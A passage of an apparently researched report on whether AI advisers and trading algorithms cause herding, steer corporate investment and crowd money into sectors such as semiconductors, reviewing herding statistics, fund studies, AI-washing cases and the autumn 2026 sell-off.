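Real trading firms differ from one another far more than simulated ones do, so these experiments may overstate the danger. Firms keep their models secret, buy different data and have different goals. A market maker may hold a share for seconds and a pension fund may hold it for ten years, so the same news can lead one to sell and the other to buy. A firm that notices its rivals making the same mistake can also profit by trading against them, which moves the price back.

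Some evidence from real markets supports this view. Sabkha and Jbir, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, studied the shares of major American financial firms from 2010 to 2025 and estimated each firm's use of AI from its annual reports. Greater use of AI did not increase herding on average, but it amplified herding when markets fell. The study measured whether the firms' own shares moved together, so it is weak evidence about what their algorithms were buying and selling. A firm may also mention AI in its annual report without using it to trade.

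August 2007 is the strongest counterexample, because firms with separate, secret models still ended up holding the same shares. Their different goals didn't protect them once some had to sell. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that diversity matters because markets of naive traders can set sensible prices only if the traders' mistakes are independent. Kim and colleagues' tests suggest that AI models' mistakes are not independent. In a theoretical model by Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), common data and faster reactions make financial crises quicker and more severe.

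The argument from diversity is more convincing for hedge funds than for AI advisers, because a hedge fund gains from having a model that nobody else has. A household that asks a popular chatbot for advice uses the same model as millions of others, and a broker has little reason to build its own.

### Minutes and years

A price change can redirect corporate investment only if it lasts long enough to affect what a company pays for capital or what its managers expect it to earn. A company may take months to approve a factory and expect to run it for decades, so a price swing that reverses within half an hour, as in the flash crash, gives its managers no reason to change their plans. Even in 1987, the Dow ended the year slightly higher than it started, despite that year's crash.

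Under the price rule in Kohli's simulation, the effect of a single large purchase on the price halves in about 27 trading days, but steady buying keeps the price up. If purchases exceeded sales by 5% of a share's normal trading volume every day, and its price typically moved 2% a day, the price would stay about 2% higher for as long as the buying continued. That alone would rarely decide whether a company builds a factory. However, the rule comes from research on much shorter periods of trading and may be a poor guide to flows that last for years.

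A long period of high share prices can have effects that remain after prices fall. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) develops a theory in which optimism about AI companies increases investment in AI equipment. The economy can then produce more, and a larger share of income goes to wealthy owners who save much of it. Some of these changes are permanent even if investors later decide that the shares were overpriced.

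Algorithms could also affect long-term investment by changing what information prices reflect. At the Atlanta Fed's conference, Foucault described research finding that American analysts' short-term earnings forecasts had improved over the years, while their forecasts for two or more years ahead had worsened. Foucault and colleagues link this to new kinds of data, which mostly help predict the near future. If investors rely more on such data, share prices may become a worse guide to projects that take years to pay off.

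Slow flows of money are harder to notice than crashes. If a million households put $100 a month into funds that an AI system recommends, they invest $1.2 billion a year without causing an unusual price move on any single day.

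## Are companies' own investment decisions being steered?

Nobody has shown that AI is steering companies' own investment, and few researchers have looked. No published study appears to have followed an AI system's ranking of projects through a real company's approval process, or traced how AI-driven demand for a company's shares led it to build a new factory. The available evidence comes from older research on share prices, surveys of finance chiefs, and experiments in which language models play the role of managers.

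### How a share price could change a project

Suppose a company is considering a project that costs $110 million and earns $10 million a year for ever. The present value of a constant yearly sum is:

value = yearly earnings / required return

If investors require a 10% return, the project is worth $100 million and the company would lose $10 million by building it. At 8.5%, the project is worth about $117.6 million and the company would gain about $7.6 million. The project breaks even at about 9.1%.

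For a company with constant profits and no debt, the same formula implies that the share price must rise by 10% to lower the required return from 10% to 9.1%, and by almost 18% to lower it to 8.5%. The steady buying in the earlier example based on Kohli's price rule raised the price by only about 2%. That would lower the required return to 9.8%, and the project would still lose about $8 million. AI-driven demand of that size could change the decision only for projects that were already close to breaking even.

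A large rise in a company's share price need not change what it builds. Stein (1996), in *Rational Capital Budgeting in an Irrational World*, pointed out that managers who think their shares are overpriced can sell new ones and keep the cash. If the project's risk warrants a 10% return, building it still costs long-term owners $10 million. Overpricing should therefore affect investment mainly when a company can't raise money otherwise, when managers want to please investors who will sell soon, or when managers mistake a high price for information about future demand.

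In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Baker, Stein and Wurgler found that investment was almost three times as sensitive to share prices at the companies most dependent on issuing shares as at those least dependent. In *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009), Polk and Sapienza found that companies with apparently overpriced shares invested more, especially if their shares changed hands quickly. They also found that companies that invested unusually heavily later had low share returns.

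*Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues, 2019) studies the effect closest to sector steering. When mutual funds had to sell shares to repay investors, competitors of the affected companies cut investment, apparently because the competitors' managers read the lower prices as bad news about the industry. However, Wardlaw (2020) showed that the usual measure of such forced sales contains the share's own return, which weakens this kind of evidence.

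Other studies found weaker effects. *Which Firms Follow the Market?* (Bakke and Whited, 2010) separated price movements that carried information about investment opportunities from those that didn't, and found that mispricing didn't affect investment, particularly at large companies. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2023) collected the rates that managers mentioned on calls with investors, and found that the return companies required from projects changed much less than their cost of capital. In the example, a manager might keep requiring 10% even after investors had come to accept 8.5%.

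These results suggest that small companies short of cash are the most exposed. Large technology companies have been less exposed because they could pay for much of their expansion out of profits, but this may be changing. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reports that their shares fell in late October as they disclosed how much cash they were burning to expand in AI. Their share prices will matter more if they need more outside money.

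### What finance chiefs say they use

AI could also influence investment from inside the company, when managers use it to forecast sales, rank projects or draft investment proposals. Surveys give very different impressions of how common this is. In Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly* (2026), 93% of chief financial officers (CFOs) said their organisations used AI across key operations. Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CFO Agenda 2026*, based on a survey with the New York Stock Exchange, found that only 8% had deployed AI tools or agents at scale in finance, while 74% said their use of AI in key finance activities was still at the planning or piloting stage. Both can be true, because a company can use AI in customer service and software while its finance department is still running trials.

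Finance chiefs seem more willing to take advice from AI than to let it make decisions. According to PYMNTS (2025), which covers payments and business technology, 48% would let autonomous AI make strategic recommendations in future, but most were wary of letting it evaluate mergers and acquisitions. These answers concern willingness and general use, so they don't show whether any company approved a project it would otherwise have rejected.

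### Language models as managers

The experiment most relevant to steering tested strategy advice. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School that put seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, through 15,000 simulations. In each, a model chose between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to automate jobs or to help the people doing them. The models usually chose the same fashionable option, which suggests they gave little weight to the details of each company. In many cases, rewording the prompt or asking for pros and cons didn't change this.

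Advice to plan for the long term isn't necessarily wrong just because many companies receive it, since such planning may suit most of them. But companies that followed it would tend to shift their investments in the same direction at the same time, and a board might not notice because the advice can look tailored to its own business.

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, asked models to move capital between the business units of a simulated company. Each model received financial data, past decisions and conflicting advice from four executives. The finance chief, for example, stressed risk, while the marketing chief stressed growing demand. The model then decided which units to take capital from, which to give it to and how much to move. Fixed rules scored each plan out of 100 and usually accepted several strategies.

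The five models' average scores ranged from 63.9 to 73.9. All five were good at producing plans that obeyed the company's constraints and weakest at judging how boldly to act. Common failures included following a single adviser, ignoring earlier decisions and defaulting to caution when the evidence was ambiguous. Defaulting to caution would keep money where it already is, while routinely following the marketing chief would send it to fast-growing units. The models were small or old by current standards, and each ran only once on each of 13 scenarios, so the ranking is uncertain.

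In Han, Qian and colleagues' *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), 11 models ran the finances of a simulated lending business for up to 132 months. Each month the agent could close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. Closing the books gave it an accurate picture of the company but meant it couldn't try to raise money that month. Only 16% of runs reached the end without running out of cash, and a model with 9 billion parameters did much better than one with 397 billion. The result is a reason not to let such models run a company's finances alone, but the agents never had to choose between projects.

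Neither simulation tests whether models favour particular sectors. Trabelsi and colleagues found that models favour AI in general advice, so an obvious next step is a swap test in which models assess two versions of an investment proposal with identical costs and forecasts, only one of which is described as an AI project.

AI forecasts could make companies' plans more alike even if companies didn't use AI to rank projects. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the CFO of a specific company on a specific date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They compared its answers with 6,075 answers from real CFOs between 2002 and 2025. Within a quarter, the model's answers varied about 75% as much as the CFOs' did. The figure was 90% for CFOs who had taken the survey before and whose earlier answers were in the prompt, but only 26% for first-time respondents.

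The model's average answer also swung more from quarter to quarter, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points compared with 6.7 for the CFOs. Companies that relied on such forecasts might therefore become optimistic and pessimistic together more than they do now. This is an extrapolation, because Graham and colleagues tested how well a model predicts managers' views, not whether it changes them. Still, it suggests giving the model plenty of information about the company before asking for a forecast, as a precaution.

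### Writing for automated readers

Companies also respond to the AI systems that read about them. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites Cao and colleagues (2023), who found that companies changed how they wrote once machines were widely reading their filings. They used download records to estimate how often programs read each company's reports. In 2011 two researchers published a list of words that count as negative in finance, and many programs came to use it. Companies whose reports programs read often then used fewer of those words, relative to other words that people would find negative.

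A company can run a draft report through the chatbots its investors use and revise it until the summary sounds favourable, although a language model that reads whole sentences is harder to game than a word list. *Reading Is Not Using* distinguishes between a model finding a disclosure and using it in its judgement, so making a report easy for a machine to read may not be enough to influence that judgement.

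Some of this adaptation is useful. US rules introduced from 2018 require companies to embed machine-readable tags in their financial reports, which makes figures easier to find and compare. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) cites early evidence by Engel that links companies' tagging choices to how far their investors are equipped with AI. It also explains that download records are a poor measure of a report's audience because a data vendor may download a file once and serve hundreds of clients. An auditor could test whether a company has gained from its wording by rewriting a report in plain language, keeping every fact, and comparing a model's assessments of the two versions.

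### Exaggerated claims about AI

Companies may also describe themselves as AI businesses because investors want to own AI businesses. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, searched about 33,000 filings by companies that had been in the S&P 500 and found 26,279 passages about AI. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, while those describing AI in actual use rose 3.3-fold, so their share fell from about 26% to 13%. The share also fell within sectors.

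Most of the added text was general or unclear rather than describing plans or pilots. This doesn't prove exaggeration, because warnings about the risks of AI also count as passages that don't describe use. Karasan classified what companies wrote without checking whether it was true. A language model classified the passages first. A human annotator then checked 1,000 of them, partly with AI help, and the results were used to correct the totals.

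Claims that are false can amount to fraud, often called AI washing. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review, covers the first three rows of the table, and the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) covers the last:

| Defendant | Claim | What the authorities alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers | AI predicts which companies will succeed, or provides expert forecasts | The firms lacked the abilities they advertised | Settled in 2024 for $225,000 and $175,000 |
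| Former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company | AI software detects fake advertising views | He fabricated results used in its share offering | Pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison |
| Founder of Nate, a shopping app that raised over $40 million | AI completes purchases without human help | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Pleaded not guilty; case still open in June 2026 |
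| GenesisAI and its founder, who raised over $5.3 million | Yearly revenue from an AI marketplace would reach up to $250 million | The forecasts had no reasonable basis | Settled in August 2026; founder to pay about $109,000 |

The sums are tiny compared with the money flowing into AI, and the number of cases is a poor guide to how common exaggeration is. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Prentice in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), SEC staff said in 2024 that companies need a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, though that statement created no new obligations.

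These cases offer another explanation for investment patterns that might look like steering. The people who invested in Nate allegedly believed a false story, and no chatbot had to recommend the company. A sector full of exaggerated claims could attract too much capital even if every AI adviser were neutral. Chatbots could also make the problem worse by repeating a company's claims to investors who never read the original.

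### Auditing a company's project decisions

An internal auditor can test for steering more directly than an outsider can, because the company has the proposals, the scores and the results. The auditor should keep the AI's original ranking, the committee's final decision and any reason for deviating from the ranking. If managers overwrite the original ranking, nobody can later measure its influence.

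A match between the AI's ranking and the committee's decision doesn't show that the AI steered the decision, since both may recognise a good project. Comparing results before and after the company adopts AI is also unreliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tests language models on this problem by asking whether AI improved decisions at firms that adopted it, given that approvals and initial returns both rose. An economic boom could have caused both increases, and early returns are weak evidence about a project meant to last for decades.

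Random assignment solves much of this problem. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then randomly showed each an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. The final portfolios of the two groups differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did, and adding a short rationale had no detectable effect. Managers spending a company's money may behave differently, but an auditor could use the same approach by sending a random half of proposals to the committee with an AI score and the other half without one.

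Take invented figures for 240 proposals of equal size:

| Proposals | Approved with AI score | Approved without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 36 of 60 (60%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | +15 points |
| Other | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 0 |

AI seems to have raised technology approvals by 15 points relative to other projects, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +40. Detecting an effect this large reliably would take roughly 1,400 proposals, more than most companies consider in several years. Asking committee members to score each proposal before and after they see the AI's score would give more precise results from fewer proposals. Some proposals should go through the same two rounds without an AI score, because people also change their minds after discussion.

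Later returns can show whether the extra approvals were mistakes. Suppose the 36 technology projects approved with AI earn an average of 10.25% a year, and the 27 approved without it earn 11%. Both averages exceed a 10% target. If AI only added approvals and the two groups of proposals were otherwise alike, the nine extra projects earned:

(36 × 10.25% − 27 × 11%) / 9 = 8%

The company would have done better to reject these projects, but the overall average doesn't show this. With only nine projects, though, one or two unusual results could change the conclusion.

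The comparison is also unreliable if managers use chatbots before proposals reach the committee. A proposal in the group without an AI score may still contain a chatbot's sales forecast, so the auditor should require managers to declare such help. Ideas that a manager dropped after a chatbot gave a discouraging answer are harder to find, because they never became proposals.

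## Can market data show that money is crowding into a sector because of AI?

Market data can show that many investors are buying the same sector, but the usual statistics can't show that AI is the reason. A chatbot's recommendation, a strong earnings report and a popular podcast can all produce the same pattern of trades. To attribute the trades to AI, researchers need to know who uses which model and what that model recommends. No published study appears to have combined that information with data on flows of money into sectors.

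### Counting buyers and sellers

The best-known herding statistic comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, and researchers call it LSV after their initials. It measures whether a group of investors is more one-sided in a share than chance would produce:

H = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

B is the number of investors in the group who increased their holding of the share over the period, and S is the number who reduced it. The benchmark p is the fraction of buyers across all the shares the group traded. AF is the average gap expected by chance if each investor decided independently.

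Suppose 100 funds trade a semiconductor share and 65 of them buy, when half would be expected to. The gap between the actual and expected proportions of buyers is 0.15. Chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.04, and subtracting it leaves a herding measure of about 0.11. Chance produces larger gaps in smaller groups. With ten funds the average is 0.12, so even if seven of the ten bought, the herding measure would be only about 0.08.

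Lakonishok and colleagues applied the measure to 341 managers of American pension money from 1985 to 1989. The average was 0.027, meaning about 53% of managers were on one side of a typical trade and 47% on the other. It was 0.061 for the smallest companies and 0.016 for the largest. When the researchers treated each industry as a single share, the average fell to 0.013, so these managers hardly herded into sectors.

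The choice of p can hide crowding into a sector. If 65% of funds buy each technology share and an analyst calculates p from technology shares alone, p is also 65% and the measure shows no crowding. The analyst therefore has to include other sectors. The measure still can't detect a move into the stock market as a whole, as Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledge. It also counts investors without considering how much each one trades, so 65 small buyers outweigh 35 much larger sellers. Order imbalance corrects for this by using amounts of money.

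The Bank of England economist Simon Jurkatis proves in *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* (2022) that the statistic underestimates herding, by 20% to 100% in simulations. To see why, suppose that in the example above, 30 of the 100 funds follow the same chatbot and buy, while the other 70 toss coins. On average, 65 funds will buy. The chatbot accounts for 15 extra buyers, because 15 of its 30 followers would have bought anyway, so the correct value is 0.15. LSV gives 0.11 because it subtracts the chance variation of 100 independent funds, when only 70 were independent.

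The size of the error also depends on how many investors trade. In one of Jurkatis's simulations, average LSV rose from 0.026 with ten traders per share to 0.056 with 100, even though the tendency to agree stayed the same. The correct figure was 0.088. If chatbots draw more people into trading popular technology shares, LSV could rise even if traders agree no more than before. Jurkatis recommends other tests for detecting excess agreement, but none separates imitation from a common cause.

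### Do shares move together?

Analysts who can't see individual trades often use prices instead. Their usual starting point is the average distance between each share's return and the market's return on the same day, called the cross-sectional absolute deviation (CSAD). They then estimate:

CSAD = α + β₁ × |market return| + β₂ × (market return)² + error

Some shares respond more strongly to the market than others, so the spread of returns normally widens roughly in proportion to the size of the market move. If investors stop distinguishing between companies on days with large market moves, the spread widens less than proportionally and β₂ is negative. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) sets out this test for Chinese shares. Chang and colleagues devised it in 2000.

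If α is 1, β₁ is 0.3 and β₂ is −0.02 (invented values, with returns in per cent), the average distance when the market moves 5% is 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2 points. Without the squared term it would be 2.5 points, and this half-point reduction is the evidence of herding.

This test is better at detecting a panic than a slow shift of money between sectors. If AI advice moved money out of food producers and into semiconductor makers, one group might rise 3% while the other fell 3%. The market would barely move, but the gap between the shares' returns would be large, which is the opposite of the pattern the test detects. Running the regression within each sector helps, but it leaves out the flow of money between sectors.

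News can also move shares together without herding. A change in interest rates affects nearly every company, and a new limit on data centres affects nearly every company that supplies them. Hwang and Salmon (2004) tried to remove such effects by measuring how widely shares differ in their sensitivity to the market and controlling for changes in economic fundamentals. Their method is meant to isolate herding that comes from sentiment, but a chatbot is only one possible source of that sentiment.

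The same limitation applies to the finding that returns moved together less during ChatGPT outages. It also applies to Kohli's fragility index, which doesn't establish why AI agents sell.

### Overlapping portfolios

Holdings show where money has accumulated, whatever happened to prices on a particular day. Researchers often compare two portfolios by their cosine similarity, which multiplies the two weights for each share, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists of weights:

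similarity = Σ(wᵢ × vᵢ) / (√Σwᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with nothing in common score 0. Because every fund owns some of the largest companies, researchers usually subtract a benchmark first and compare the differences that remain. Those can also score below 0. The result then depends heavily on the benchmark, as this invented example shows:

| | Technology | Health care | Energy |
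|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Fund B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Benchmark 1: market weights | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Benchmark 2: average of the two funds | 45% | 35% | 20% |

The two funds' similarity is 0.87 when measured against the market and −1 when measured against their own average. Both hold a larger share of technology than the market, but one must hold a smaller share than their average. With hundreds of funds, measuring against the average lowers their similarity less, but it still removes any tilt they all share.

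Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, found that the measured change in similarity between investment managers' positions depends on the benchmark. In the reported holdings of 1,556 American managers from 2013 to 2025, similarity rose by 228% when measured against their combined portfolio, but by only 28% against the average manager. In a wider sample of managers with at least $500 million, similarity rose by 421% against the combined portfolio and fell by 16% against the average manager.

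The largest companies account for much of the change. Before subtracting any benchmark, Meng and Chen found that similarity between managers rose by 67%, but by only 13% once they removed the ten largest holdings. Managers who kept their shares in the largest technology companies would have looked more alike as those shares rose. The trend also starts in 2013, almost a decade before ChatGPT. Overlap is therefore a poor measure of AI's influence, though it is useful for measuring how many investors a fall in one sector would hurt.

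### Do AI funds hold the same shares?

Funds that say they use AI offer a more direct comparison. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), the largest European study, searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds and found only 145 funds that said they used AI or machine learning to invest. Those still operating in early 2024 managed just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the assets in the main type of EU retail fund. AI was the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of the 145, and these held 5% of the group's assets. Only one fund mentioned using generative AI, in a marketing document.

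Many more funds probably use AI without advertising it. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports that 55% of 131 managers surveyed by the consultancy Mercer had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, mostly for research and analysis. Few used it to construct portfolios or execute trades.

ESMA also measured how much European funds of all kinds invested in 83 companies linked to AI. Between early 2023 and June 2024, these companies grew from 9% to 14% of the average actively managed share portfolio. This was mainly because their share prices rose, since the funds owned about 2% of the companies' total market value throughout. The same companies' weight in the MSCI World index also rose, from 28% to 33%. The funds' tilt toward AI companies was therefore +5 points compared with their own past but −19 points compared with the world index, partly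 because many European funds buy mostly European shares.

ESMA doesn't report these holdings separately for the funds that use AI, so the study can't show whether those funds favoured AI companies more than other funds did.

Three other studies compare how AI funds trade or perform, and they disagree. In *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability* (2025), Leung, Wong and Lu of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority found evidence of crowding. They had ChatGPT read fund prospectuses and compared 2,698 funds that used AI with similar funds that didn't, from January 2022 to June 2024. When the other AI funds raised their combined holding of an asset by 1%, an AI fund raised its own by about 0.18%. The figure for funds without AI was 0.14%.

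Funds that used AI to estimate asset values traded like one another, as did funds that used it to analyse market sentiment. Funds that used AI for different purposes tended to trade independently or in opposite directions. In months of market stress, the sentiment funds cut their holdings of risky assets by about 10%, while the valuation funds increased theirs by about 2%. The two groups could therefore partly offset each other in a sell-off.

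Leung and colleagues compared each fund with all the others in its group, apparently including funds run by the same company. Such funds often share analysts and house views, which could account for some of the similarity. Meng and Chen excluded pairs of funds with the same adviser. They found that returns moved together slightly less among funds whose advisers disclosed using AI, and that these funds' selling overlapped slightly more in three periods of stress, by 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

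In the August 2025 draft of the third study, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu reported that AI hedge funds' returns moved together more than those of other hedge funds. In the 2026 version, they reported that the returns moved together less.

All three studies depend on what funds choose to say about themselves and on how those statements are classified. Leung and colleagues identified 4,827 AI funds among about 87,000, a rate roughly 17 times ESMA's. They covered funds worldwide, and their search terms included older techniques such as cluster analysis and text mining. When Meng and Chen had a second language model apply their rule to the same extracts from advisers' brochures, its labels agreed only weakly with the first model's (a kappa of 0.34). With the second model's labels, the returns of AI funds moved together significantly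 less than those of other funds.

### A regression that could attribute the flow

To connect crowding to AI, researchers could test whether investors buy more of the sectors that their particular model prefers. They would estimate the following for each group of investors, such as the customers of one broker, in each sector and month:

net buying = β × (prior tilt × use) + controls + group's usual buying of the sector + effect of the month + error

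Net buying is the group's purchases minus sales in the sector, as a percentage of its share portfolio. Prior tilt is the model's tilt toward the sector, measured before the month begins. Use is the share of the group's money held by investors who consult that model. If users hold 20% of the money and the tilt is 10 points, users who followed the model completely would shift 2% of the group's portfolio. β estimates the fraction of that shift that happens in a month. The regression should also include tilt and use separately, so that β doesn't reflect a general taste for popular sectors or a general difference between users and others.

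The controls cover four other reasons to buy:

- earnings news, measured by company results and changes in analysts' forecasts
- the sector's past returns, over several different periods
- the amount and tone of media coverage
- index changes, which force index funds to buy companies that join an index and sell those that leave

These controls will never be complete, and past returns and media coverage are the hardest factors to control for. Suppose semiconductor shares double in 2025. Journalists write thousands of articles about them, a developer trains a model on those articles, and the model released in 2026 recommends semiconductors. Investors who have never used a chatbot keep buying because they saw the same rise. The model's tilt then predicts their buying without causing any of it. Web search makes this problem worse because a chatbot's tilt can then respond to that morning's prices.

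Measuring AI's tilt toward a sector before the buying rules out only later news as a cause of both. A trend that began before the measurement can still drive both. Controlling for past returns helps, but it can remove part of AI's influence if earlier buying by AI users helped produce those returns. Controlling for media coverage has the same problem when AI wrote some of it.

A model update offers a way around much of this problem, because it can change the tilt overnight for some investors and not for others. Suppose an update cuts a model's tilt toward semiconductors from 10 points to 2. The figures below are invented:

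| | Broker A: 20% of money uses the model | Broker B: 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Net buying before the update | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Net buying after | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Actual change | −0.4 points | −0.1 points |
| Change if users followed the model completely | −1.6 points | −0.4 points |

News about semiconductors should reach both brokers' customers, so the analyst compares the changes in buying at the two brokers. Buying fell by 0.3 points more at Broker A than at the other broker. The extra fall would have been 1.2 points if customers had followed the model's advice completely, so the estimate of β is 0.3 / 1.2, or 0.25. An update that makes a model recommend a sector less strongly while the sector's price is still rising would be especially informative, because trend-following would lead users to buy more.

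With data from many brokers over many months, researchers could estimate a separate effect for each sector in each month, which would control for all news that reaches every broker's customers equally. They would still need to check that Broker A's customers don't simply react more strongly to news, for example by repeating the analysis with the tilt of a model that few of either broker's customers use. This should give a β near zero.

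AI use is the hardest variable to measure, because brokers and AI companies hold most of the data. *Generative AI and Asset Management* inferred it for professional funds from how well AI-generated signals explained changes in their holdings. A study that uses this method must infer AI use from trades made before the ones it tries to explain. Otherwise, a fund whose purchases happened to match the signals would count as a heavy user, and those same purchases would then look like evidence that AI had influenced it.

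Researchers have made this kind of attribution for a human adviser. In *Coordinated Noise Trading*, Da, Larrain and colleagues studied Chilean pension savers who followed an influential advisory firm's frequent recommendations to switch between share funds and bond funds. The recommendations mostly followed short-term trends, yet they produced large, coordinated flows that moved prices and made markets more volatile. The researchers knew when the firm made each recommendation and how much money moved afterwards. Chatbots, however, advise customers privately, in different words each time, and nobody publishes a complete record of the advice.

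### AI shares and the sell-off of autumn 2026

AI-related shares are the obvious case to examine, because language models often favour technology and these shares attracted very large sums in 2025 and 2026. Earnings explain at least part of their rise. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?* that the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and investors could have noticed that growth without help from a language model.

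Growth in AI use may also explain returns across a wider range of companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks shares by their exposure to AI, using weekly data on AI consumption from January 2024 to April 2026. The most exposed shares earned higher returns, even after the study accounted for movements in technology, semiconductor and AI-themed funds. This premium was absent in a market where investors paid attention to AI but listed companies were further from the leading edge of the technology. Enthusiasm alone should have raised prices there too, so the premium more likely reflects real exposure to AI. However, the study compares few markets, and they differ in many other ways.

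Index funds are another possible explanation. They held 55% of American fund assets at the end of 2025, up from 34% in 2016, according to *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* (Alsahli, 2026). Even an index fund that holds stocks at their market weights puts more new money into the largest sector than into any other. If technology makes up 35% of an index, $35 of every $100 invested goes to technology stocks. AI advice could add to this when it steers people toward such funds, as GPT-5.2's general advice tended to do.

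People have also been enthusiastic on their own, and some have invested with borrowed money. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called AI-related valuations "elevated" and warned about rising leverage, including among individual investors. Alsahli argues that chatbot users could become a new crowd of this kind, all applying the same reasonable method and making the same mistakes. This is a forecast, and the article gives no evidence that it has already happened.

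These explanations can all hold at once, but they predict different patterns of buying:

| Explanation | What investor-level data should show |
|---|---|
| Earnings growth | Buying follows results and forecasts, among AI users and others alike |
| Index funds | Buying in proportion to market weights, whatever the news |
| Human enthusiasm | Buying rises as much among people who don't use AI |
| AI advice | Buying is higher among a model's users, and changes when its tilt changes |

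The sell-off in autumn 2026 gives clear evidence of crowding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. By 11 November Nvidia had lost 22.6% in a month. Thoelcke cites the Bloomberg reporter Nishant Kumar, who said that hedge funds trading shares, credit and economic trends had all lost money together. One fund that specialised in AI lost 33% in October but was still up for the year.

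Multi-strategy hedge funds divide their money among separate teams so that some will gain when others lose. Losses across so many kinds of fund suggest they were exposed to the same bet, as the quantitative funds were in August 2007. Thoelcke concludes that investors unwinding crowded positions explain the fall better than a collapse in AI companies' prospects. But those prospects had also changed during October, as investors began to worry about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether they could get enough electricity, and Nvidia faced a board inquiry.

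AI shares fell again around the world on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's record share offering. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) notes that Caterpillar, which supplies power equipment to data centres, also fell, and that Meta and Microsoft no longer served as havens. An analyst would probably find heavy one-sided selling and highly similar portfolios in these weeks, but neither would show whether the sellers had bought on AI advice.

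AI advice may even have softened the fall. The three models that Zhang tracked kept recommending large technology shares after market falls, so investors who followed them would have kept buying while hedge funds sold. AI agents with automatic risk limits might have sold instead. Nobody has published the trades of AI users during the sell-off, so it is unknown whether they softened or deepened it.

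### How large could the effect be?

A rough calculation can at least show whether AI advice could plausibly have moved a sector. It multiplies four quantities:

extra demand = assets × use × part of the portfolio moved × tilt

The table applies this to semiconductor shares. All the inputs are assumptions, including that individuals worldwide choose $20 trillion of share investments for themselves and that semiconductor companies are worth $10 trillion in total.

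| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets individuals choose for themselves | $20 trillion | $20 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Share of that money whose owners act on AI advice | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Part of their portfolios they move | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Tilt toward semiconductors | 2 points | 5 points | 25 points |
| Extra demand | $1 billion | $10 billion | $250 billion |
| Price rise if $1 of demand adds $1 of value | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
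| Price rise if $1 of demand adds $5 of value | 0.05% | 0.5% | 12.5% |

The usage figures start from eToro's survey, in which 19% had used AI to choose or change their holdings. The middle case is lower because younger people use AI more and usually have less money. No survey shows how much of their portfolios AI users moved, so those percentages are guesses. The 5-point tilt is similar to the technology tilt that Winder and colleagues found. The 25-point tilt is roughly what the portfolios in Carlin and colleagues' study would have if semiconductors made up 15% of the benchmark. The high case would require everyone who acts on AI advice to ask for market-beating shares and get a similarly tilted portfolio.

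The last two rows reflect disagreement about how far demand moves prices. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that a dollar flowing into the stock market as a whole raises the market's value by about $5. Moving a dollar from one sector to another should have less effect, because investors can swap an expensive share for a similar one more easily than they can find a substitute for shares as a whole. The true figure for a sector probably lies between the two rows. The calculation also assumes a single, lasting shift in demand and leaves out professional investors who trade with or against it.

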